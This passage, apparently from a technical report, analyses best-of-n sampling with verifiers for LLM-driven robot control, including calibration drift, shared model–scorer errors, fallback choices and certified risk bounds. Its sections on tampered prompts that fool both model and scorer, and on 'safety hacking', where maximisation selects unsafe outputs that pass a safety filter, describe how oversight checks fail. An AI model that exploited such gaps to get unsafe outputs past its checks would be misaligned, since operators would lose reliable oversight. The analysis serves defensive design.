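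Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programs in 2024. They drew 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and went through them in random order until one passed the standard tests or they reached the limit on attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no program that passed earned 0. They repeated this 1,000 times with different orders.

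With a penalty of 4, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues compared, even though attempts themselves carried no penalty. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best budget was zero. As in the table, programs that passed only after many attempts were more often wrong, because the tasks fell mostly into an easy group and a hard group. The error rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

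In a two-group model fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision is then 84 per cent at the first attempt, 58 per cent at the second and 42 per cent at the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average.

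Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90 per cent of the programs that passed were correct. In one example, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. A robot's score can have the same gap, for instance if nobody tested the weights on a slope.

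Cutting the budget from five attempts to two would lower false acceptances in the 90:10 mixture from 7.7 to 5.4 per cent of all inputs, but it would also lower the share of inputs that get a good candidate from 87.2 to 76.8 per cent. Recognising the hard inputs and abstaining on all of them would be better on both counts, with false acceptances at 4.1 per cent and good candidates at 85.5 per cent.

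The threshold rule does the reverse: it uses an average of 3.8 queries on a hard input and 1.5 on an easy one. Among 221 papers on distributing a model's computation across inputs, Bae found at least 13 whose methods also give the hardest inputs the most attempts. One of these methods keeps sampling until an answer reaches a confidence threshold.

Hard inputs are difficult to recognise in advance. In Bae's tests, the best guide was how often a related model had solved the same problems before, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.93 with the true success rates. When Gemini and Claude judged difficulty from the text alone, the correlation for the weakest models was only 0.36 to 0.40, about the level at which such information stopped being useful. For a robot, this favours recording past results for each type of task over asking a language model how hard a new task looks.

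### Changes after calibration

The error rates can also change while the system is in use. To detect this, an operator needs to log the prompt, the model's version, every candidate with its predicted score, the number of tries, whether the system fell back, and the realised score after the run. The next table starts with the 90:10 mixture and a budget of five, then changes one thing at a time. The numbers are invented to show the direction of each effect.

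| Situation | First candidate passes | Average tries | No candidate passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 60.8% | 1.74 | 5.1% | 91.9% |
| Hard inputs rise from 10 to 40 per cent | 45.2% | 2.42 | 19.1% | 78.9% |
| A slippery floor spoils a quarter of the runs that would have been good | 60.8% | 1.74 | 5.1% | 68.9% |
| New model: a rises to 0.9 on easy inputs, f rises to 0.3 on all inputs | 78.9% | 1.33 | 1.4% | 89.2% |
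| Model and scorer misread a tenth of the prompts in the same way | 63.7% | 1.67 | 4.6% | 82.3% |

The first three columns of figures are available immediately, while precision requires realised scores. Only the rise in hard inputs makes the figures in those three columns look worse. The slippery floor leaves them unchanged, and the other two changes improve them.

Realised scores also take time to accumulate. A drop in precision from 91.9 to 82.3 per cent means about 18 bad runs in 100 instead of 8, which is easy to notice. The drop to 89.2 per cent after the change of model would take nearly 900 runs to distinguish clearly from chance, but the jump in the pass rate would be obvious within about 100 inputs. An operator should therefore investigate any sudden change in the pass rate, even one that looks like an improvement.

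### Unfamiliar conditions

A learned predictor is reliable only for cases that resemble its training data, and some cases that don't are easy to detect. Wei and colleagues generated training tasks in which the controller plans 10 to 30 steps ahead and the largest permitted input is between 0.1 and 10. A prompt that asks for 50 steps is outside that range, so software can flag it before querying the model. Wei and colleagues also discarded generated tasks whose trajectories diverged or left the permitted region. This avoids numerical problems but leaves few training examples of the systems most likely to misbehave.

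Other departures do not appear in the prompt. If a floor becomes slippery or a motor wears out, the prompt stays the same, and so do the predicted score, the pass rate and the number of tries. The only sign is that realised scores start to fall below the predicted ones.

Some gap between accepted candidates' predicted scores and their actual results is normal, because the filter selects for high predicted scores and some of those are high only by error. The operator should compare the gap with its size during calibration, not with zero. Recording whether each score was too high or too low also helps, because overestimates cause false acceptances, while underestimates mostly cause retries.

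If the error is typically 0.24, as in the CERES experiments, the average gap over 25 independent runs would be within about 0.1 of its usual value 95 per cent of the time. A lasting drop of 0.2 would therefore show up within a few dozen runs. A drop in only one type of task would take much longer to notice, unless the operator groups the log by task.

The predictor of Wei and colleagues keeps most of this information already. After each run, it stores the prompt, the predicted score, the interval around the prediction and the realised score. It also adjusts the width of later intervals by a simple rule, adaptive conformal inference. For intervals that should contain 80 per cent of the realised scores, the rule is

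new α = old α + γ × (0.2 − miss)

where α is the error rate used to set the next interval, γ is a step size, and miss is 1 if the realised score fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, every hit raises α by 0.01 and every miss lowers it by 0.04. If one run in five misses, these steps cancel out. If four runs in ten miss, α falls by 0.10 over ten runs and the intervals widen. (The published version runs several step sizes side by side and favours those that have worked best.)

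After a change in conditions, the rule widens the intervals until they again contain about 80 per cent of the scores. An operator who watches only that percentage may conclude that the problem has gone away, although the predictions are still poor. A falling α or steadily widening intervals are better warnings.

### A new model behind the same filter

A better language model should raise precision, since more of its candidates are good, but it can also raise f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, an October 2026 study by Srinivasan Iyengar of Microsoft Research, compares 17 models on the HumanEval problems. The standard tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Ranking all 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by this rate (a correlation of 0.97). The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on a second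 set of coding problems.

The likely reason is that better models' mistakes are less obvious. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that weak models often produce surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which make their wrong answers easier to reject. These errors become rarer as models improve. For example, a weak model might include a negative number in a list of weights, while a stronger one might write a plausible list that suits a different robot.

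This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar presents the result as a replication of theirs, but the two studies measure different things. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues measured what share of the passing programs were wrong, which also depends on how often the model writes a correct program. Suppose a weak model is right 20 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, and the tests accept every correct program. With the false-acceptance rates above, the strong model's wrong programs pass 20 times as often, but it writes so few of them that 96.7 per cent of its accepted programs are correct, compared with 94.3 per cent of the weak model's.

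The new model can still make the whole system less safe, as in the table. There, a improves only on easy inputs, while f rises on all inputs. On hard inputs, precision falls from 32 to 14 per cent, and these inputs now pass more often. The robot runs a bad list on 10.7 per cent of all inputs, up from 7.7 per cent, even though the pass rate, the number of tries and the number of fallbacks all improve.

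Recalibrating the threshold may solve the problem when the score is graded. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong maths answers from a large and a small Llama 3.1 model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving all of the larger model's answers higher scores, right or wrong. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so the designer has to add harder tests.

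Hosted models can change without any action by the operator. The version number in the log helps detect this if the provider reports it accurately. If the pass rate jumps on a particular day and the prompts have not changed, a new version is a plausible cause.

### Errors that the model and the scorer share

On a hard input, the score usually rejects several bad candidates before accepting one, so the log shows several tries. It may show only one if the candidates share an error that the score tends to accept. Suppose a score accepts 2 per cent of ordinary bad candidates but 90 per cent of those that rest on one particular misreading of the prompt. If that misreading accounts for one bad candidate in eleven, f is still 0.1 on average. But when the model misreads a prompt this way, its first candidate will probably pass. These inputs need about 1.1 tries on average and receive high predicted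 scores, so the log does not distinguish them from the easiest inputs until the robot has run.

Asking more judges may not help. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, each judged by eight language models. A third of these answers passed at least six of the eight judges. A single verdict from a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7 per cent of wrong answers and 93.1 per cent of correct ones, while a majority vote of nine such verdicts accepted 53.4 and 95.5 per cent. The vote therefore increased false acceptances proportionally more than true ones, and on 61 per cent of the problems it lowered the highest precision that resampling could reach.

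Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict is more likely. If each verdict has a 25 per cent chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine accepts it 5 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 75 per cent, the majority accepts it 95 per cent of the time. On the graduate-level science questions, each verdict was more likely to reject than accept most wrong answers, so a majority of nine cut false acceptances by a quarter and improved precision. A designer can find out which case applies by testing the judges on labelled examples.

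The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a scorer from a different company reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The difference may come from the task. The first result rests largely on models answering multiple-choice questions, and the second on models judging which of two answers is better, which is closer to what a filter does.

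Switching to a different type of scorer may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and instructions that leave conventions unstated, but its data cannot show which of them are responsible.

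Consistency checks have the same limit. A system might ask a model the same question in two forms and reject answers that contradict each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that an internally consistent shared error produces no contradictions. If two models both treat a smaller priority number as a more important goal, they will agree on every prompt, however it is phrased.

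A simulator or a physical test is more independent, because neither relies on interpreting the prompt to determine how the robot will move. To look for shared errors, an operator can use either one to check a random sample of candidates that passed on the first try with high scores. Ordinary reviews would miss these errors because they tend to concentrate on inputs that needed many tries.

### Tampered inputs

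The model and the scorer can also fail together because someone has altered their shared input, which in the running example is the prompt.

Suppose someone reverses the order of the user's four priorities before the prompt reaches the system. The model then writes weights for a robot that puts saving effort first, and the predictor estimates how well the robot will meet that goal. If software also computes the realised score from the altered priorities, a robot that never moves can earn 0.85, although it would earn only 0.42 under the user's real priorities. The predicted and realised scores agree, the pass rate is normal, and there is no sign of a fault in the log.

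The operator can defend against this by keeping some of the evidence where the tampering cannot reach it. They can store the user's original priorities separately, compare them with the logged prompt, and compute the realised score from the stored copy. The realised score would then be 0.42, and the gap would be visible after the first run. Measurements need the same protection, because a false position can corrupt both the controller and the score if both rely on the robot's own position estimate. The motion-capture cameras in the CERES experiments are a useful second source because they observe the robot from outside.

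Tampering can succeed even if it fools the scorer only occasionally, because each retry gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. The log would then show many tries and many fallbacks, as it does for hard inputs. To help distinguish the two, the log should also record each input's source, network connection and time of day, because altered inputs are more likely to share one of these, while hard inputs tend to share a type of task.

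## Taking the best candidate when none passes

If all n candidates fail, step 7 of the loop uses the one with the highest predicted score. This choice is justified in Weitzman's search problem, where opening a box reveals its true value and the searcher loses nothing by keeping a small reward. A robot's predicted scores, however, contain errors, and using a bad list of weights can do more harm than standing still.

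### Which inputs reach the fallback

The fallback acts mostly on hard inputs. In the earlier mixture of 90 per cent easy and 10 per cent hard inputs, the odds that an input is hard are about 4.5 to 1 after four rejections and about 11.5 to 1 after five. With a budget of five, 5.1 per cent of inputs reach the fallback, and about 92 per cent of those are hard.

Real failures also cluster on particular problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now outdated model, had an average success rate of 27 per cent on 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. With the success rates measured for each problem, the figure is only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

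The candidates left over on such inputs are poor. On an easy input, 34 of every 100 candidates fail, and 7 of those 34 (20.6 per cent) are good ones that the score underrated. On a hard input, only 0.6 per cent of rejected candidates are good. If the score is only pass or fail, the five candidates tie and the system picks one at random. That pick is good in about 2.2 per cent of fallbacks. Even a perfect ranking would find a good candidate in only 8.1 per cent of fallbacks, because usually none of the five is good. The table shows the effect on all inputs.

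| Fallback after five failures | Good candidate runs | Bad candidate runs | No candidate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 87.2% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Use a random rejected candidate | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Use the best rejected candidate, perfectly ranked | 87.6% | 12.4% | 0% |

A designer who tests only first attempts will greatly overestimate how often the best candidate is good when none passes. Among first candidates that fail, 16.2 per cent are good, because most of them come from easy inputs.

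Whether to use the leftover candidate depends on the harm that abstaining does. Let p be the chance that the candidate is good, c the harm of a bad run and h the harm of abstaining, both measured against the benefit of a good run. Using the candidate is better if

p − (1 − p) × c > −h

With p = 0.022 and c = 4, the left side is −3.89, so the leftover candidate is the better choice only if abstaining is almost as harmful as a bad run.

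The failures are also evidence about the particular input. *BARS* (2026), which samples answers one at a time to find the most common one, can refuse a question when its samples suggest that the question is difficult. The paper contrasts this with general results on abstention, such as Kotte's minimum rate, which bound how often a system must abstain but do not determine what to do with an individual question.

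All this treats candidates as either good or bad. But if the threshold of 0.70 is a performance target and not a safety limit, a list of weights that would earn 0.65 is nearly as useful as one that passes. Rejecting low-scoring candidates can also be a mistake in software repair. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a coding agent fixed 32.5 per cent of reported faults with one attempt at each. When a verifier discarded every patch that scored below 0.5, the agent fixed only 25.1 per cent, because some correct patches scored too low and there was no second attempt. If a wrong patch does no more harm than no patch, as in that benchmark, it is better to use the rejected patch than to submit nothing.

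### Why the highest score overstates quality

Suppose a predicted score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent draws from the same distribution, with a mean of zero. If a candidate scores 2, quality and error each account for half of that on average, because nothing distinguishes them statistically. The expected true quality is therefore 1. For normal distributions with variances V_q for quality and V_e for error, the general formula is

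expected quality = score × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

If the error variance is three times the quality variance, a score of 2 corresponds to an expected quality of only 0.5.

Choosing the highest of several scores makes a large positive error more likely, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. In an example from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, every option is worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 3 estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2. The overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, after fixing an error in their simulation. The overestimate is therefore largest when all the candidates are about equally good, or equally bad because the model has misread the prompt.

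In the running example, if all five lists would earn a realised score of 0.40, and a candidate-level predictor has independent, normally distributed errors of 0.24, the typical error in the CERES experiments, then at least one list's predicted score reaches the threshold of 0.70 in 43 per cent of cases. In the other 57 per cent, the fallback uses the list with the highest predicted score, which averages 0.57 and so is 0.17 too high. Without the threshold, the same choice would also be made in the cases with the highest predicted scores, and the average would rise to 0.68.

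The usual remedy is to pull each score towards the average, as in the formula above. This can change the order of the candidates only if some scores are more reliable than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels have random errors, and the highest says 60. Choosing that box yields 45 coins instead of 50. A fallback could make the same mistake by choosing a candidate with a rough prediction of 0.65 over one that scored 0.60 in a careful simulation.

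Only some scores need this correction. Even when a noisy measurement, such as a single simulated run from a random starting position, is right on average for every candidate, its highest values will be too high. A predictor trained to minimise squared error, like the one in the running example, already gives predictions closer to the average. Its high scores can therefore be right on average, but only for cases like its training cases. After five failures, the remaining cases are mostly hard, so the designer should estimate the correction from calibration runs in which nothing passed.

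*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates finding the best option from estimating how good it is, and shows that the right correction depends on which of these is the aim. A fallback that can abstain has to do both, because it needs the order of the scores to pick a candidate and an accurate estimate of its value to decide whether to run it.

*Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which ranking errors lowered the success rate. A learned model predicts the result of each sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. In a test on 48 pools of sequences, this method succeeded in 29.2 per cent of them. When the researchers replaced the predicted outcomes with those they recorded after executing every sequence, the figure rose to 50.0 per cent, and ranking by the true physical error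 gave 54.2 per cent. Larger pools contained more sequences that could not work but had a lower predicted cost than any that could. The paper notes that this can happen even if the individual predictions get no worse, since a larger pool has more chances to include such a sequence.

Ranking candidates by score can also be less reliable on hard inputs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested Weaver, a score that combines several weak verifiers. On maths problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct in 86 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with about 81 per cent for selection by language-model judges. On graduate-level science questions, it was correct in about 43 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 49 per cent when using a single judge's verdicts.

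### Safety hacking

A designer might try to make the fallback safer by using two scores. In the running example, the first score could check whether the robot stays in the permitted region, and the second could predict its performance. If no list reaches the performance threshold, the system takes the list with the highest predicted performance among those that passed the region check.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse a system that draws N candidates, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest score from a reward model. If the safety model rejects all of them, the system abstains. They call it "safety hacking" when the system selects a candidate that passes the safety model but is unsafe.

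Selecting an unsafe candidate takes two errors. The safety model must let some unsafe candidates through, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination, and the reward model must score some of them above the safe ones. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate then amplifies the contamination by an amount that depends on how often safe and unsafe candidates get very high scores (the upper tails of their score distributions).

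For any score t, let A be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B be the same chance for an unsafe draw. The system is certain to pick an unsafe candidate if no safe one that passes scores above t and at least one unsafe one does. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least

(1 − A)ᴺ − (1 − A − B)ᴺ

Suppose that safe candidates never score above some value t, and that 1 per cent of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score above t. If any of the N candidates is of this kind, the highest-scoring candidate that passes is unsafe. With independent draws, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 5 per cent for 5 candidates, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500.

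In the general condition, t can rise with N. The chance of picking an unsafe candidate approaches 100 per cent if N × A, the expected number of safe candidates above t, shrinks to zero while N × B, the expected number of unsafe ones, grows without limit. With normally distributed reward errors, this happens if the errors are more spread out among the unsafe candidates that pass than among the safe ones.

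A low average scoring error does not protect against selecting an unsafe candidate, because unsafe candidates can be arbitrarily rare. If one draw in 1,000 produces an unsafe candidate that passes the threshold and outscores every safe one, about 3,000 draws give a 95 per cent chance of selecting such a candidate.

In a toy problem simulated by Wachi and colleagues, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe but passed anyway, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60 per cent. Safe candidates had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. When the system returned a candidate, it was unsafe 2.3 per cent of the time at N = 1 and 99.96 per cent of the time at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200.

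Changing only the spread of the errors for unsafe candidates showed how much the upper tail matters.

| Standard deviation of reward errors for unsafe candidates | Share of selections that were unsafe at N = 8,192 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (same as for safe candidates) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 1.2 | 99.98% |

With equal spreads, the unsafe share had fallen to zero by N = 32, because the unsafe candidates' lower true reward kept them from being selected. If the filter let no unsafe candidates through, the share was zero at every N.

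A robot's query budget is much smaller than 8,192. With the original spreads, picking the highest-scoring of five candidates would select an unsafe one about 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent when picking a passing candidate at random. With only five candidates, the safe candidates' higher true reward still outweighs the wider errors, so a small budget avoids the amplification in this example.

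The main test used 714 prompts from three collections designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used another model, the HarmBench classifier, to label responses as safe or unsafe, so the measured rates of unsafe responses also depend on that classifier's accuracy.

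The researchers repeated the selection with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. An unsafe response can be selected because no safe one passed or because it outscored the safe ones, and the last two columns separate these cases.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe response passed (N = 256) | Unsafe response outscored the safe ones (N = 256) |
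|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Replacing Beaver with Skywork turned the increase into a decrease, with the same responses, filter and safety labels. Beaver gave very high scores more often to unsafe responses that passed the filter, while Skywork gave them more often to safe ones. A designer can make the same comparison by plotting the predicted scores of safe and unsafe candidates that pass the safety check. The plot only covers values of N up to the sample size, so Skywork's good result at 256 does not guarantee a good result at larger N.

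The changes were also far smaller than in the toy problem. With Beaver, the unsafe rate rose by less than half when N increased 256-fold. As N grew, Beaver's scores for the selected responses kept rising, but a separate rating by GPT-5 mini, which covered both safety and usefulness, fell.

### The threshold rule and coverage control

Accepting the first passing candidate avoids this amplification, because it is equivalent to picking one at random from all that pass. Wachi and colleagues used random selection as their baseline, and in the toy problem its unsafe rate stayed near the original 2.5 per cent at every N. The threshold rule therefore doesn't remove the contamination, but it doesn't add to it as long as some candidate passes.

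Falling back to the best candidate reintroduces maximisation. With two scores, the fallback works the same way as the study's selection whenever a candidate passes the safety check but none reaches the performance threshold. With a single score, it picks from candidates the filter has rejected, a case the study does not cover because its system abstains. In the 90:10 mixture, about 98 per cent of the rejected candidates that reach the fallback are already bad, so maximisation can do little to raise that share.

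A compromise is to favour high scores without always choosing the highest. Wachi and colleagues call this coverage control, because the selection continues to cover most of the candidates that pass. In their version, constrained pessimistic sampling, each passing candidate with reward r gets a weight

max(0, (r − λ) / β)

The designer chooses β, and software finds the λ that makes the weights average 1, then draws a candidate at random in proportion to the weights. For passing candidates with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, β = 1 gives selection chances of about 16, 24, 26 and 34 per cent. With β = 0.1, the best candidate has an 87.5 per cent chance, the second best has 12.5 per cent, and the other two have none. The method limits rewards to a fixed range beforehand so that a single enormous score cannot dominate the selection.

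If a random passing candidate is unsafe with probability κ, this method selects an unsafe one with probability at most

κ + √(range / β × κ × (1 − κ))

The bound does not depend on N, but it can be loose. For the toy problem, with κ = 0.025, a range of 4 and β = 1, the bound is 34 per cent, while the measured rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent. Lowering β to 0.02 raised the measured rate at N = 8,192 to 15.2 per cent, because the selection came close to always taking the maximum.

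Coverage control cannot identify unsafe candidates, and it can increase unsafe selections when the reward model ranks candidates well. With Skywork at N = 256, it selected unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent when taking the maximum. The analysis also assumes independent draws. Wachi and colleagues suggest loops that use the scores to steer later candidates may amplify errors more, but they did not test this.

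### Alternatives to the best candidate

The other options use something that does not come from the failed batch. None of them is safe in every situation.

| Fallback | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain and wait for a person | the machine can stay as it is until someone responds | it is moving, falling or running out of time |
| Hold the last accepted action | conditions change slowly compared with the wait | the action was right only for an earlier state |
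| Switch to a backup controller | engineers have tested it from the current state and it takes over early enough | the machine has already left the states the backup can handle |
| Use the best candidate and raise a failure flag | a bad result does little harm, or something downstream acts on the flag before execution | the controller executes the candidate regardless |

**Abstaining** is simplest in the running example because the robot has not started. If it is standing on the floor, it can stay there while the user rewords the prompt. A drone in the air can wait only as long as its battery lasts, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop.

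A person can also do more than approve or reject. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) built a rubbish-collecting robot that requests help when its language model detects a failed action. A remote operator steers the robot through the difficulty, then reports the outcome in ordinary language so the model can update its plan. Without that report, the model would keep planning from an outdated picture of the scene, and the robot may, for example, keep trying to pick up an object from a table after knocking it off.

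When a command to a machine gets lost, a common response is to hold the last action. The alternative is to set the input to zero. *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) reports that earlier research found neither option better in general, so designers have to simulate or test both. Li, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses*, consider holding much better in most cases, especially while a system is moving from one state to another.

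Holding the greenhouse's heater setting for another minute is probably harmless. But if the warehouse robot from the first section holds a speed of 1.2 metres per second for another half second, it travels another 0.6 metres. The free aisle it needs rises from 0.95 to 1.55 metres, so a command that was safe half a second ago may no longer be safe.

It is better to prepare a sequence of commands in advance. *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot* (2018) describes a robot that would fall over if its motors were cut. Its remote controller predicts the next few states and sends a command for each, enough to cover more lost messages in a row than the designers expect. If a message fails to arrive, the robot uses the next command on the list. MPC already computes such a list at every step and normally discards all but the first command. Because the commands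 rely on predictions, the list can cover a short gap but not a long outage.

In the running example, the last list of weights that passed corresponds to the last action. Reusing it is reasonable if the new task resembles the old one, but not if the user has since changed the priorities from speed to low effort.

Backup controllers are part of an approach roboticists call assured autonomy. A capable controller runs the machine inside a region where engineers have established that it is safe. Outside that region, a simpler, more cautious controller with well-understood behaviour takes over. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that systems built on large general-purpose models typically have neither a certified region of this kind nor a verified fallback with formal conditions for switching to it.

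*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) stresses that the switch must also come early enough for the backup to prevent the violation. Failed queries reduce the time left to switch. With 5 metres of free aisle, the warehouse robot can travel for about 3.4 seconds, covering 4.05 metres, before it has to start its stopping procedure. If a query and its scoring take 2.5 seconds, only one attempt fits, and five attempts would end about nine seconds too late. Alternatively, the backup controller can drive the robot slowly from the start and hand over only when a candidate passes, so that no urgent action depends on the queries.

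For the robot that needs seven weights, the backup could be a default list that engineers have tested on that platform. The list would not match the user's priorities exactly, but if it worked on even a quarter of the hard tasks, it would do far better than the leftover candidates, which are good about 2 per cent of the time.

### A failure flag with a valid bound

Returning the best candidate is easier to defend if the system also reports a trustworthy estimate of that candidate's risk. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, a November 2026 study by Robert Lefringhausen and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, gives such estimates for plans that an optimiser computes. The simulated test case is a vertical farm that must yield 8 kilograms of tomatoes per square metre after 100 days. The plan sets the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for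 each remaining day, and its risk of missing the yield must be at most 5 per cent.

Nobody knows the crop's exact growth parameters, so the software generates many simulated crops consistent with the measurements so far. It designs a plan using 400 of them, tests the plan on 5,000 new ones and counts the failures. The Clopper–Pearson method then turns the count into an upper bound on the risk. If the bound is above 5 per cent, the software gives more weight to avoiding failures and tries again, up to eight times.

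To apply the union bound, the framework divides a total error probability of 0.1 per cent equally among the eight tests, which leaves 0.0125 per cent for each. This makes each test only slightly stricter, as it can certify a plan with up to about 195 failures in 5,000, compared with about 203 for a single attempt.

The error probability covers all eight bounds together, so the lowest is valid even though the software selected it for being the lowest. This avoids the optimizer's curse without a later correction. The bound is also valid for a plan that fails. In one run, the lowest bound for a comparison planner that ignored the measurements was 8.26 per cent, so an operator would know that the plan had missed the 5 per cent limit and by how much.

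The attempts also become more cautious if nothing passes. The weight on avoiding failures, which ranges from 0 to 1, rises in equal steps over the last three attempts until it reaches 1. A weight of 0.4, for example, would rise to 0.6, 0.8 and then 1. The last attempt therefore minimises risk and ignores cost, which makes it a more suitable fallback than another draw from an unchanged prompt. A language-model loop could similarly ask for more cautious weights after each failed attempt, although the user's priorities would then count for less.

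In 200 simulated runs with 25 days left until harvest, the planner certified a plan in 155, and all of those reached the target yield. In 8 of the other 45, even an optimiser that knew the crop's true parameters and future found no workable plan. A planner that used the measurements but ignored the remaining uncertainty produced a plan in 191 runs and missed the target in 119 of them. The certified plans had a median cost 24 per cent above that of the optimiser with perfect knowledge.

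The method took an average of 108 minutes on eight processor cores, which is acceptable for a farm that changes its settings once a day. A robot could use a smaller test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a single candidate fails at most 5 per cent of the time takes 59 simulated runs without a failure, the same number as before. If five candidates share the 5 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion, each gets 1 per cent and needs 90 failure-free runs. Testing all five would take 450 runs, and the bound would apply to the real robot only as far as the simulator resembles it.

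In a second test, the framework replanned every five days during operation for the 155 runs with a certified first plan. If a later attempt to certify failed, it applied the plan with the lowest bound until the next round. This happened in 2 runs, and none of the 155 missed the target. Replanning also lowered the extra cost from 24 to 14 per cent.

Each certificate covers only the plan made at that time, so five plans with a risk of 5 per cent each could have a combined risk of up to 25 per cent. If the whole run needs a guarantee, the paper suggests dividing the permitted risk among the rounds, which would leave 1 per cent for each of the five. Applying a flagged plan is defensible on the farm because the worst outcome is a poor harvest and the operator has days to react. A vehicle that did the same at every control step would need a backup controller that responds to the flag before the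 motors act on the plan.

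## Best-of-n selection on robots and vehicles

The robot in the running example needs only one good candidate per run, because the MPC keeps the same seven weights throughout. On other robots, a model chooses every movement, which can take hundreds of decisions per task. Researchers have tested best-of-n on several of these robots, mostly without a threshold.

### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and returns a movement for a robot. For an arm, this is typically seven numbers: three for how far the gripper should move, three for how far it should turn, and one for whether it should be open or closed. The robot executes the movement, takes new images and queries the model again. Many models return a chunk of several consecutive movements, and the robot executes some or all of them before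 the next query.

Developers train these models on recordings of people operating robots. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 intervals and generates one token per number, so sampling at a temperature above zero gives different candidates. π0 and π0.5 take several steps to turn random noise into a chunk of movements, so new noise gives a new candidate.

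The system applies best-of-n afresh at every decision. Researchers call the scoring model a verifier, although it only estimates quality.

### Scores learned from demonstrations

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on recordings of a robot arm. For each recorded situation, a VLA proposed several actions, and in every pair of proposals, the one closer to the recorded action counted as better. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling, and the team used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model as the verifier.

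In operation, RoboMonkey draws five actions from OpenVLA and decides by majority vote whether the gripper should be open. It then fits a normal distribution to the other six numbers in each action, draws 16 candidates from it and executes the one that the verifier scores highest. Drawing from a normal distribution takes almost no time, but if some of the first five actions pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the distribution may be centred on the obstacle.

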